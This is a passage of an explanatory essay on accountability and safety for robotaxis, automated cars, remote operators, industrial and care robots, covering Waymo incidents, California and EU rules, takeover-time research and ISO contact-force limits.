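A district police official said that nearly all human drivers who receive one citation for passing a bus never receive a second. Comparing Waymo to a single driver is a little unfair, because its cars in Austin do the work of many drivers and would receive more citations than any one person even if they drove better. The violations after the update are more serious evidence against the company, because Waymo knew of a specific danger to children, said it had dealt with it, and kept operating at the same times and places while the problem continued.

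### Blocked emergency vehicles

A robotaxi can also do harm by stopping. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, describes about 1,500 stalled vehicles, but the California State Assembly's figure of 1,593 counts stops, and one car could have stopped several times.

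California's new rules address such failures. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically, and that companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. A company that ignores the closure may have its permit restricted or lose it.

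Cities objected that the law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene when a car crashed or blocked a road (Cal Cities, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, 2026). A second statute, SB 1246, became law on 30 September 2026 and will require local technicians to attend these incidents. It also requires remote drivers to be in the United States, and companies to tell local authorities where their cars are when a whole fleet fails.

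IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 for blocking emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The violations are not crimes. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), a city or county must bring a civil action to collect the fine and receives the money if it wins. The law does not take effect until 1 July 2028.

Thirty minutes is also a long time in an emergency. If a car held up an ambulance for 25 minutes, the patient might die and this penalty still wouldn't apply. Cortese's office cites a driverless car that became stranded near a grass fire in August 2025 and says an officer needed approximately 30 minutes to reach and move it, so even that incident might not qualify.

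*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), from the free-market research group Reason Foundation, objected that an earlier version of the bill was too rigid and argued that regulators should set performance standards instead. This is a reasonable objection to fixed staffing rules, since a company might clear its cars faster by remote control than by sending a technician. It is a weaker objection to the fine for blocking responders, which depends on how long the car was in the way, not on how the company moves it.

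Federal action is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, told robotaxi companies to stop their cars from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month (KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026)). The warning came days after Waymo cars sat idle in San Francisco's heavy Fourth of July traffic. Waymos in the city had stalled, run out of battery and needed towing (Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026)).

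Later that month Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, proposed the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. It would set national standards for dealing with emergency services, including a 24-hour hotline and electronic closures like California's. Waymo supports the bill. San Francisco's fire chief said many of the measures were already in place there, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). If the bill passes, it will probably make more difference in cities where robotaxis have just arrived.

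### Does a fine on a company do the same job?

Punishing a bad driver is supposed to discourage dangerous driving, keep dangerous people off the road and express society's disapproval. Fining a company serves some of these purposes better than others.

Fining the company can discourage bad driving very effectively if the fine is large enough, because the company can correct every car in its fleet with one update, whereas a ticket to a human driver improves only that person's driving. But a $10,000 fine is small for a company with thousands of cars. If technicians in a city cost $2 million a year and operating without them led to 20 such fines a year, the company would save $1.8 million a year by doing without the technicians and paying the fines.

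Rules for taking dangerous drivers off the road are harder to apply to a fleet. California can suspend the licence of a person who collects four penalty points within a year, but that limit would be far too strict for a whole fleet. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to September 2025, or about 22 million a year, as much as about 1,700 people driving 13,000 miles each. Those people could collect more than 5,000 points in a year without anyone reaching four. But a limit of 5,000 for Waymo would be far too generous, because one software fault could cause all the violations. Regulators would do better to ask how often an error occurs per mile and whether it continues after the company has had time to fix it.

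Restricting the fleet is the closest equivalent to taking away a driver's licence. Until 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now limit a fleet's size, hours, roads or weather conditions, and lift the limits once the company shows it has fixed the problem. On 17 November 2026, the DMV ordered Waymo off every freeway in the state. *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents* (Price, 2026) reports that the DMV cited cars entering construction zones. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard".

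That order seems better than a fine. It removes the danger at once and gives Waymo a strong commercial reason to fix the fault, while leaving its cars on city streets, where they have a good safety record. It could still go too far if people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway ride with more dangerous human drivers instead, so the DMV should compare the two risks when deciding how long to keep the restriction.

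Fines and restrictions do little to express disapproval. Shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine, and the managers who made the decision may have left. A bereaved family may want someone to answer in court for the death, but there may be no one who deserves to be punished. Philosophers call this a retribution gap.

### Should companies face criminal charges?

The best argument for corporate offences is that regulators' fines can become an ordinary business expense. A criminal conviction carries a stigma that a civil penalty does not, and a trial can bring out what managers knew. It also makes sense to charge the company when the fault lies in how it organised the work. In Tempe, perhaps no single employee was guilty of a serious crime, but the NTSB traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture.

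Opponents can reply that regulators act faster and need less proof. The DMV took Waymo off the freeways without showing that anyone had a guilty mind, whereas Vasquez's case took more than five years from the crash to the sentence. Engineers who fear prosecution may also be less willing to report near misses, which could make the cars more dangerous. And a conviction may add little, since a court cannot imprison a company and usually has to fine it.

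The legal scholar Thomas Weigend proposes a middle course, which Gless and Whalen-Bridge summarise. A company could be guilty of a crime because of what its robot did, but only if people acting for the company were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling it. This would spare a careful company whose car did something nobody could have foreseen. It might still be too broad, because a jury can easily find some decision that looks negligent in hindsight.

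Gross carelessness is a better threshold, and British law on corporate manslaughter already uses it. Prosecutors must show that a company's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected, that this caused a death, and that the way senior managers ran the business played a substantial part. For less serious failures, a regulator who can restrict a fleet quickly is likely to prevent more injuries than a prosecutor. But the regulator needs accurate information to do this, so there is a good case for making it a crime to lie to the regulator even when nobody has been hurt.

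Uber's conduct in Tempe would be a difficult case under the British test. The company held back emergency braking, did not plan for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and relied on a single safety driver whom it supervised poorly. A jury might well think this fell far below a reasonable standard. But Uber could answer that it had trained the driver to watch the road and was entitled to expect her to do so.

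## What can fairly be asked of a person who supervises a machine?

Legislators who distrust a machine often require a person to watch over it. The safety driver in Tempe had that job, as does anyone at the wheel of a Level 2 car. The requirement protects the public only if the supervisor can notice a problem, understand it in time and act on it; otherwise, it mostly determines who gets the blame.

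### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a good driving system is a similar task, and it gets harder as the system improves, because a driver who sees a mistake every ten minutes stays more alert than one who sees two a year.

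In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, and the car reminded them to pay attention 3,858 times, roughly once every three miles. The drivers usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the wheel, which ended the reminder but did not prove that they were watching the traffic.

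A Level 2 driver cannot count on a useful warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in 2025. When the steering systems reached their limits, the cars warned the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane. Nobody can reliably respond that fast, so the driver must already be watching when the warning comes.

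It is fair to expect a Level 2 driver not to watch television or search the floor for a phone, but much less reasonable to expect an hour of unbroken vigilance from someone with nothing to do. Manufacturers that sell Level 2 systems know that attention will lapse, and they can fit cameras that track where the driver is looking.

### How long it takes to regain awareness

At Level 3 the user may look away, so the time they need to retake control matters more. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one analysis it cites, of 520 takeover cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A sizeable minority of drivers take much longer than the mean.

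These times run only until the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. A driver can do either without yet understanding the traffic. Experiments that measure understanding find longer times. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness.

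*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a simulator experiment that tracked the eye movements of people who drove throughout and of others who took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Those who drove throughout detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than those who had 4 seconds. Drivers who took over needed at least 8 seconds' notice to anticipate hazards as well as those who drove throughout. In a similar experiment, 50 people played a game on a tablet while the car drove. Those who had 4 seconds to take over looked at 29 per cent of the hidden hazards, and those who had 6 seconds looked at 47 per cent.

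Drivers who feel no urgency take even longer to resume control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in non-critical conditions, according to EE World.

Suppose a car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour, or about 36 metres per second, gives its user ten seconds to take over.

| What has happened | Time since the request | Distance covered |
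|---|---|---|
| An average driver has begun to steer or brake | 2.7 seconds | 98 metres |
| A distracted driver has regained awareness | 7 seconds | 253 metres |
| A driver can anticipate hazards as if driving all along | 8 seconds | 289 metres |
| The ten seconds have run out | 10 seconds | 361 metres |
| Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver has taken over | 25.7 seconds | 928 metres |

Ten seconds is therefore enough for many people, but it leaves a driver who needs 8 seconds only 72 metres to act on what they have seen. Most of these figures come from simulators, and Liang and colleagues warn that times in real cars can differ substantially.

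A much earlier takeover request is not always better, because drivers may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long that driver will need in that situation and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time.

### The rules on handover

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 kilometres per hour. The car must check that the user is in the driver's seat, wearing a seat belt and available to drive. If the user ignores a request to take over, the car must slow down and stop by itself, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It should not brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres per hour, it would therefore travel at least 520 metres after the request began before stopping.

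Under the regulation, the car, not the user, must brake or swerve if a collision is imminent, even during a handover. This division of work is sensible because a person reading email cannot respond in time to a lorry that pulls out two seconds ahead.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before authorising a car that may hand over control, a minister must be satisfied that the transition period is long enough for the user to prepare and take over. The Act doesn't fix the period's length in seconds. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends, and must cope safely if nobody responds. But the user's immunity from prosecution for the car's driving ends with the period, even if they were doing their best. If ministers base the period on average drivers, the law will treat some slow but conscientious people as though they had been careless.

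German law requires more of the user of a Level 3 car, who must take over without delay when the car prompts them and also when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer handle the driving. That second duty is reasonable if smoke is coming from the bonnet, but it would be unfair for a court to apply it to faded lane markings, because the same law lets the user stop watching the road.

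### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and decide not to use the system or stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

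Article 14 also requires companies to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. Awareness is a weak remedy, because a driver can know that attention fades and still stop paying attention, and a hospital can warn its staff about over-reliance while giving them too little time to check the machine's recommendations. The duties to make a system easy to interpret and stop will probably do more good, since an inspector can test whether a company has met them.

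The article has little direct effect on road vehicles. The Act leaves cars to the EU's type-approval rules, and only requires the European Commission to take the oversight requirements into account when it writes new rules under that system. For AI in many other products, the original timetable delayed these duties until August 2027, and in 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them further.

### What Waymo's remote staff do

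A robotaxi has no driver to take over, but remote staff can help when needed. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They respond to requests from a car, which does not have to follow their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the company's US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle.

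Other companies set different limits. Tesla told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Markey questioned Tesla and six other companies, and his office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in, and all assured him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo is right that its remote staff do not steer the cars, but incorrect information from them can be just as dangerous as a steering error.

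#### Where the staff sit

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. The Office of Rep. Buddy Carter (2026) had already written to the Department of Transportation to ask for an inquiry into foreign-based staff, citing road safety and national security.

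Critics point to the delay in the connection. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second could matter to someone steering a moving car, but it hardly matters to someone deciding whether a stationary car may go around a lorry, because the decision itself takes far longer.

Unfamiliarity with American traffic law is a better reason for concern. Waymo's staff abroad need a local driving licence but not an American one, and a foreign driver might not know the rules on school buses. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant in the school bus case had a US licence, but gives no evidence either way. A test on American traffic law would address the problem more directly than a rule about where staff work.

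Lawmakers have mostly focused on where remote workers are located. A federal bill on driverless trucks would require both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). California's SB 1246 will apply its location rule only to remote drivers, so it does not affect Waymo's assistants in the Philippines. But the final text of SB 1246, which the bill-tracking website GovBuddy reproduces, is inconsistent on this point, because its opening findings state that anyone "providing remote input" must be in the country.

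#### How many cars each person handles

Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, although some of the cars will be parked. An early version of California's SB 1246 would have required one remote worker for every three passenger cars, according to a California Senate analysis. A later version would have required one for every five, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation. The legislature dropped the ratio before passing the bill.

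In its analysis, the Assembly committee cited an experiment from Coventry University. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people watched three to nine simulated cars and decided which needed help from a separate operator. They performed best with five to seven cars and tended to call for help unnecessarily with only three. The paper reports that they could cope with brief surges to nine cars without a significant loss of performance, but the university's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time* (2025), describes a considerable drop at nine.

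The experiment's participants watched continuously, while Waymo's assistants only answer questions, so the experiment does not show that Waymo has too few staff. To have its whole fleet watched continuously, Waymo would need 600 people on duty at five cars each. Even then they could prevent few collisions, since the participants took an average of 13 seconds to respond, and a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 174 metres in that time.

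For staff who answer cars' requests for help, the busiest moment matters more than the average. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, or 34 an hour for each person on duty. If every ride led to one 30-second request, each person would be busy for 17 minutes an hour. But if a power cut made 1,000 cars ask for help at once, each person would face about 14 requests, and the last cars would wait around seven minutes. SB 1246 will require companies to have enough staff to respond immediately to every request, unless the phone network itself has failed. That is a better rule than a ratio of staff to cars, but regulators cannot enforce it properly until companies disclose how often their cars ask for help.

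### Germany's technical supervisor

German law requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can remotely switch off its automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The government's draft of the law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), explains how this was meant to work.

Suppose a fallen tree blocks a lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line. The car stops in a safe state, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to approve. If the supervisor instead chooses a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out. Nobody has to watch the car for the whole journey, but when it stops like this, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once.

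These demands are fairer than those on a Level 2 driver, because the car has to detect when it is reaching its limits and signal for help with time to spare. They still depend on that detection working, since a supervisor cannot correct an error that the car never signals.

In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, asks the government to let a company serve as technical supervisor. Its employees would do different parts of the job on its behalf, much as they will for Britain's licensed operators. Bitkom also objects to the formal qualifications that supervisors need, arguing that a general academic degree does not show that someone can work safely with a particular driving system.

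A good argument for the proposal, which Bitkom does not stress, is that a single employee has no control over staffing, software or the quality of the video feed, so the company should answer for those. But nobody in the company may then feel responsible for approving a dangerous manoeuvre. Germany could reduce that risk by making the company the legal supervisor and still requiring it to record which employee approved each manoeuvre.

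### The surgeon beside the robot

Surgery comes closer to the ideal of a supervisor who is skilled and present. Many surgical robots, including the widely used da Vinci, are not autonomous, because the surgeon directs each movement from a console. Some orthopaedic robots act more autonomously. With TSolution One, a knee-replacement robot, the surgeon plans the cuts from a scan, and the machine then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches and can stop it.

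A surgeon can supervise a surgical robot well for reasons that have little to do with the robot's quality, and none of them apply to a driver supervising an automated car on a motorway. The surgeon made the plan and knows what the next cut should look like. A clamp holds the patient's leg still. If the surgeon stops the robot, a minute's pause usually doesn't harm the patient, and the surgeon can finish by hand.

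They may not last as robots take on soft tissue, which moves. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight gallbladders taken from dead pigs, without human help. If such robots reach patients, surgeons will watch more and operate less, and may lose some of the skill that makes them useful supervisors.

There is some evidence from colonoscopy that doctors may lose skill when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced Polish doctors who began using AI to spot growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before they began using it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics might explain the fall. Even so, a hospital that expects surgeons to take over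 from a robot should at least give them regular practice in operating without one.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

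One of her original examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Many early accounts blamed human error, although the information in the control room was misleading.

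Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little experience of flying by hand at high altitude, and suddenly had to do it at night with unreliable readings. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled. This was pilot error, but automation had left him with little of the practice that might have prevented it, and he had to take over when flying by hand was especially difficult.

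Elish's idea is a useful warning against stopping an inquiry at the last person who touched the controls, but it does not show how much blame that person deserves. Some operators neglect clear duties they could easily have fulfilled, and a company's failings do not excuse them.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) give a more exact account of when people are in control. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and set two conditions for it.

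- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Both conditions can be met without anyone holding a steering wheel or watching a screen. A driverless car with no operator could be under meaningful human control if it reliably slowed for children and its makers understood how it drove and took responsibility for it. A person with a stop button, however, might still lack control if they could not tell when to press it.

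The Key Largo crash shows how a Level 2 system can fail the tracking condition. George McGee's foot was on the accelerator, so the Tesla was responding to his physical command, but it did not respond to the strong reasons he had for wanting it to stop at the end of the road. Whether the tracing condition was met is less clear. McGee knew that he was supposed to watch the road, but a driver who learned about the car from optimistic advertising may not know what it cannot do. Tesla's engineers knew much more about its limits, so the crash can be traced to them at least as plausibly as to him.

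In the school bus case, the law requires drivers to stop because children may be crossing. Waymo's car failed to respond to that risk after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The assistant may have understood the rule but not known how much the car would rely on the answer. The people who designed the question, trained the staff and decided what the car would do with a reply were better placed to know.

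Critics object that both conditions are hard to measure. A late passenger has a reason to want the car to hurry, and a pedestrian has a reason to want it to slow down, so someone must first decide which reasons count. A car may also pass thousands of tests because it has learned a cue that often accompanies the right reason, such as a bus's yellow color, and then fail to slow for a white bus. People's understanding also comes in degrees, and it is not obvious how much is enough.

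Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have tried to make the account more practical, partly by proposing that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Regulators can test parts of this by measuring how many ordinary users regain awareness before a handover ends, asking owners what their car cannot do, and checking whether remote staff have enough information to refuse a request. If a tenth of users needed 15 seconds to understand the road situation, a manufacturer could not defend a 10-second handover by pointing out that the average driver touches the brake within 3 seconds.

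## What protects people who work and live beside robots?

Most people who share a space with robots, unlike a surgeon beside a surgical robot, lack the training and authority to stop them. Warehouse packers, care home residents and pedestrians all depend on the choices of the people who designed and installed the machines. The rules that protect them are oldest and most exact in factories, where they cover even how hard a robot may knock a worker's hand. Hardly any rules deal with people who grow attached to a robot or who are given one when they wanted human company.

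### Keeping robots and workers apart

The traditional protection is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when somebody opens it. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, also lets people share a space with a working robot. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard's 2011 and 2025 editions, which both recognise four methods for doing this. The robot can stand still while someone is in its space, or a worker can guide it by hand. It can also keep its distance by stopping before anyone reaches it, or keep moving gently enough that a collision should not hurt.

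Keeping a safe distance requires a calculation. Suppose a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot arm, which is moving towards them at 1 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. In those 0.4 seconds, the worker covers 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.25. The sensors must therefore trigger the stop when the two are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement errors. The method for calculating this distance was once only in a supplementary document but is now a mandatory part of the standard.

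The 2025 edition also requires protection against hackers, who could otherwise switch off a robot's safety functions. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, it no longer treats any robot as safe for collaboration in itself, and only a particular application can qualify. That is sensible, since an arm that is harmless when it moves cardboard may be dangerous when it holds a knife.

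### How hard may a robot hit a hand?

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets limits for robots that may touch people. It treats the robot and the hand as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. When the spring is fully compressed, it has absorbed an energy of ½*μv*², and a spring under force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

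*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

- *v* is the speed of the robot relative to the hand, in metres per second.
- *F* is the highest permitted force, in newtons.
- *k* is the stiffness of the hand, in newtons per metre.
- *μ* is the "reduced mass" in kilograms, where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*<sub>R</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>H</sub>. Here *m*<sub>R</sub> is the effective mass of the robot and *m*<sub>H</sub> that of the hand.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the standard's values for a hand, which are a permitted force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 0.6 kilograms. The permitted force doubles to 280 newtons for a brief impact from which the hand can recoil. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts, plus the full mass of anything it is carrying. An arm with 30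 kilograms of moving parts and no load therefore has an effective mass of 15 kilograms.

| Contact | Permitted force | Reduced mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand that can recoil | 280 N | 0.58 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Trapped hand, with the mass of a free hand | 140 N | 0.58 kg | 0.67 m/s |
| Trapped hand, treated as immovable | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.13 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 3.4 kg | 0.13 m/s |

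The two results for a trapped hand differ by a factor of five. Zanella and colleagues explain that the specification lowers the permitted force when a hand might be trapped, but does not change the mass in the formula. A hand pinned against a table cannot recoil, so it absorbs nearly all the robot's energy. They conclude that the official method may underestimate the danger. An employer whose robot could trap a hand should use the lower speed.

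Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes these contact limits unchanged. The annex that contains them is advisory, according to Hartmann and colleagues, but companies that install robots for this kind of contact must now measure the forces and pressures.

Measurement is a major improvement on the formula, which can be badly wrong. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, drove two robot arms into a measuring device hundreds of times. The force varied by more than 100 per cent depending on where in its reach the arm struck. The formula permitted dangerous speeds in some positions and slowed the robot unnecessarily in others.

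The limits rest on uncertain evidence. Zanella and colleagues trace them partly to a University of Mainz study that measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. Behrens and Zimmermann's *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (2021) says instead that the limits came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on people. By then, researchers at Fraunhofer IFF, a German institute, had tested more than 100 people and proposed replacements. Disappointingly, the 2025 edition kept the old numbers.

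Stricter limits also slow robots down. A robot that cannot tell which part of the body it might hit has to keep to the speed allowed when it could trap someone's face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a robot with better information could sometimes move more than ten times as fast and stay within the limits. Employers therefore have a commercial reason to buy better sensors, but also to assume too readily that nobody's head will be in the way.

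### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

Following ISO 10218 can help a manufacturer show that it has met its legal duties. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak edition, describes the standard as one voluntary way to comply with the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006.

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace that directive on 20 January 2027 and will apply directly in every member state. It keeps the general duty to design safe machines and adds rules for machines that learn. If a machine-learning component performs a safety function, such as detecting a person in the robot's path, an independent body must assess it before sale. A robot that adapts its behaviour must communicate its planned actions to operators in a form they can understand. The manufacturer must also ensure that data on the robot's safety decisions are kept for a year, which gives some factory robots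 a limited version of the recorder that Winfield and Jirotka proposed.

The AI Act would have added a second set of duties for the same components. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, says in its own *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the European Commission will instead write AI requirements for machinery under the Machinery Regulation.

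Lawyers describe the deadline of 2 August 2028 differently. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives it as the last date for adopting the new rules, while SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the Commission must adopt them in time to apply from that date. High-risk AI in other regulated products also has until then, a year later than originally planned. So for about 18 months, the Machinery Regulation's provisions on learning machines will apply without the additional AI requirements, including those on human oversight.

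One set of rules for each machine is easier to follow than two, and the delay does not have to leave workers unprotected. But the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, whereas KAN describes the planned requirements as covering health and safety. A robot that is physically safe but works less well around people who have darker skin or use wheelchairs might receive less scrutiny under machinery law, unless the fault puts those people in danger.

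The United States has no federal workplace standard specific to robots. Its safety regulator relies on employers' general duties, rules on guarding and shutting down machines, and the industry's own standards.

### What the injury figures show

Robots rarely kill workers. Layne (2023) found 41 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017, or fewer than two a year. Most involved stationary robots, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. A fence does little to protect a technician who has to work inside it, so reliable ways of cutting the power matter at least as much.

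Serious injuries are more common. Sanders and colleagues (2024) searched severe injury reports to the US safety regulator from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. Stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures. The reports leave out less serious injuries, so they cannot show how often robots hurt people overall.

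They also leave out the injuries robots prevent by taking over dangerous tasks. Gihleb and colleagues (2022) found that American workplaces in areas with more industrial robots had fewer injuries. But robots can also make the tasks left to people harder. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found that Amazon warehouses with robots had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries than those without, but 77 per cent more non-severe ones. A likely reason is that when robots bring shelves to workers, the workers walk less but repeat the same movements faster. Limits on contact force don't address these injuries, because the robot never touches the worker.

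### Humanoid robots

Factory safety rules usually treat cutting the power as the safest response to an emergency, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. If a 70-kilogram humanoid has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 620 joules. That is more than a thousand times the limit for a hand under the formula above, which is about half a joule, though not all of the energy from the fall would go into one person's hand.

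Since 2025, ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. Meanwhile, some companies have kept humanoids in areas that people may not enter while the robots are working. This is safe but removes much of the reason for building a robot in human shape.

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel sued the American company Figure AI, where he had been head of product safety, for wrongful dismissal. He alleged that he had warned executives that its humanoid robots could fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door while malfunctioning. Figure denied his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. A published standard would help in disputes like this, because both the engineer and the company could refer to whether the robot had passed a specific test.

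Other disputes concern jobs. After Hyundai announced plans to use Boston Dynamics' Atlas robots in manufacturing, its union in South Korea declared in January 2026 that no humanoid would enter the company's plants without an agreement between labour and management. Safety standards don't protect these workers from being replaced by robots that are safe to work beside.

### Should robots look after people?

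ISO 10218 does not cover home, healthcare or public-service robots. ISO 13482 covers the physical hazards of personal care robots, such as tipping over while helping someone stand up. The main ethical objections to care robots are not about physical hazards. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) lists deception and one-sided bonds among the dangers, and notes that people tend to treat moving robots as social beings even when they know better.

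Robert and Linda Sparrow (2006) argued that a robot companion benefits an older person mainly by deceiving them. If a woman is happy because she believes a robot seal loves her, her happiness depends on a mistake. Defenders reply that people enjoy dolls and films without being deceived, and that staff can tell residents the seal is a machine. That answers the objection for residents who can remember what they are told. But someone with advanced dementia may believe the seal is alive however often staff correct them, and it seems cruel to take away something that comforts them. Still, their comfort is not a good reason for a manufacturer to design a robot that claims to have feelings.

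The loss of human contact is a more serious objection. Suppose a home gives each of 40 residents three 15-minute sessions a week with a robot. If the sessions replace time with staff, the manager could save 30 hours of work a week, close to a full-time job, but the residents would lose company they probably valued more. If the residents would otherwise have sat alone, they lose no human contact.

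Evidence from Japan on how robots affect care workers is mixed. Economists found that nursing homes that adopted robots tended to employ more care workers. James Wright, an anthropologist who observed a Japanese care home, found that robots often created extra work because staff had to move, clean and supervise them. Despite these findings, a home with a tight budget could still cut staff.

Dignity can count for or against a robot. One adult may feel humiliated when staff hand them a robotic toy animal, while another may prefer a machine to a stranger when they need help using the toilet. Since people differ, the best protection is a real choice, which requires the care home to have enough staff to help those who refuse the robot.

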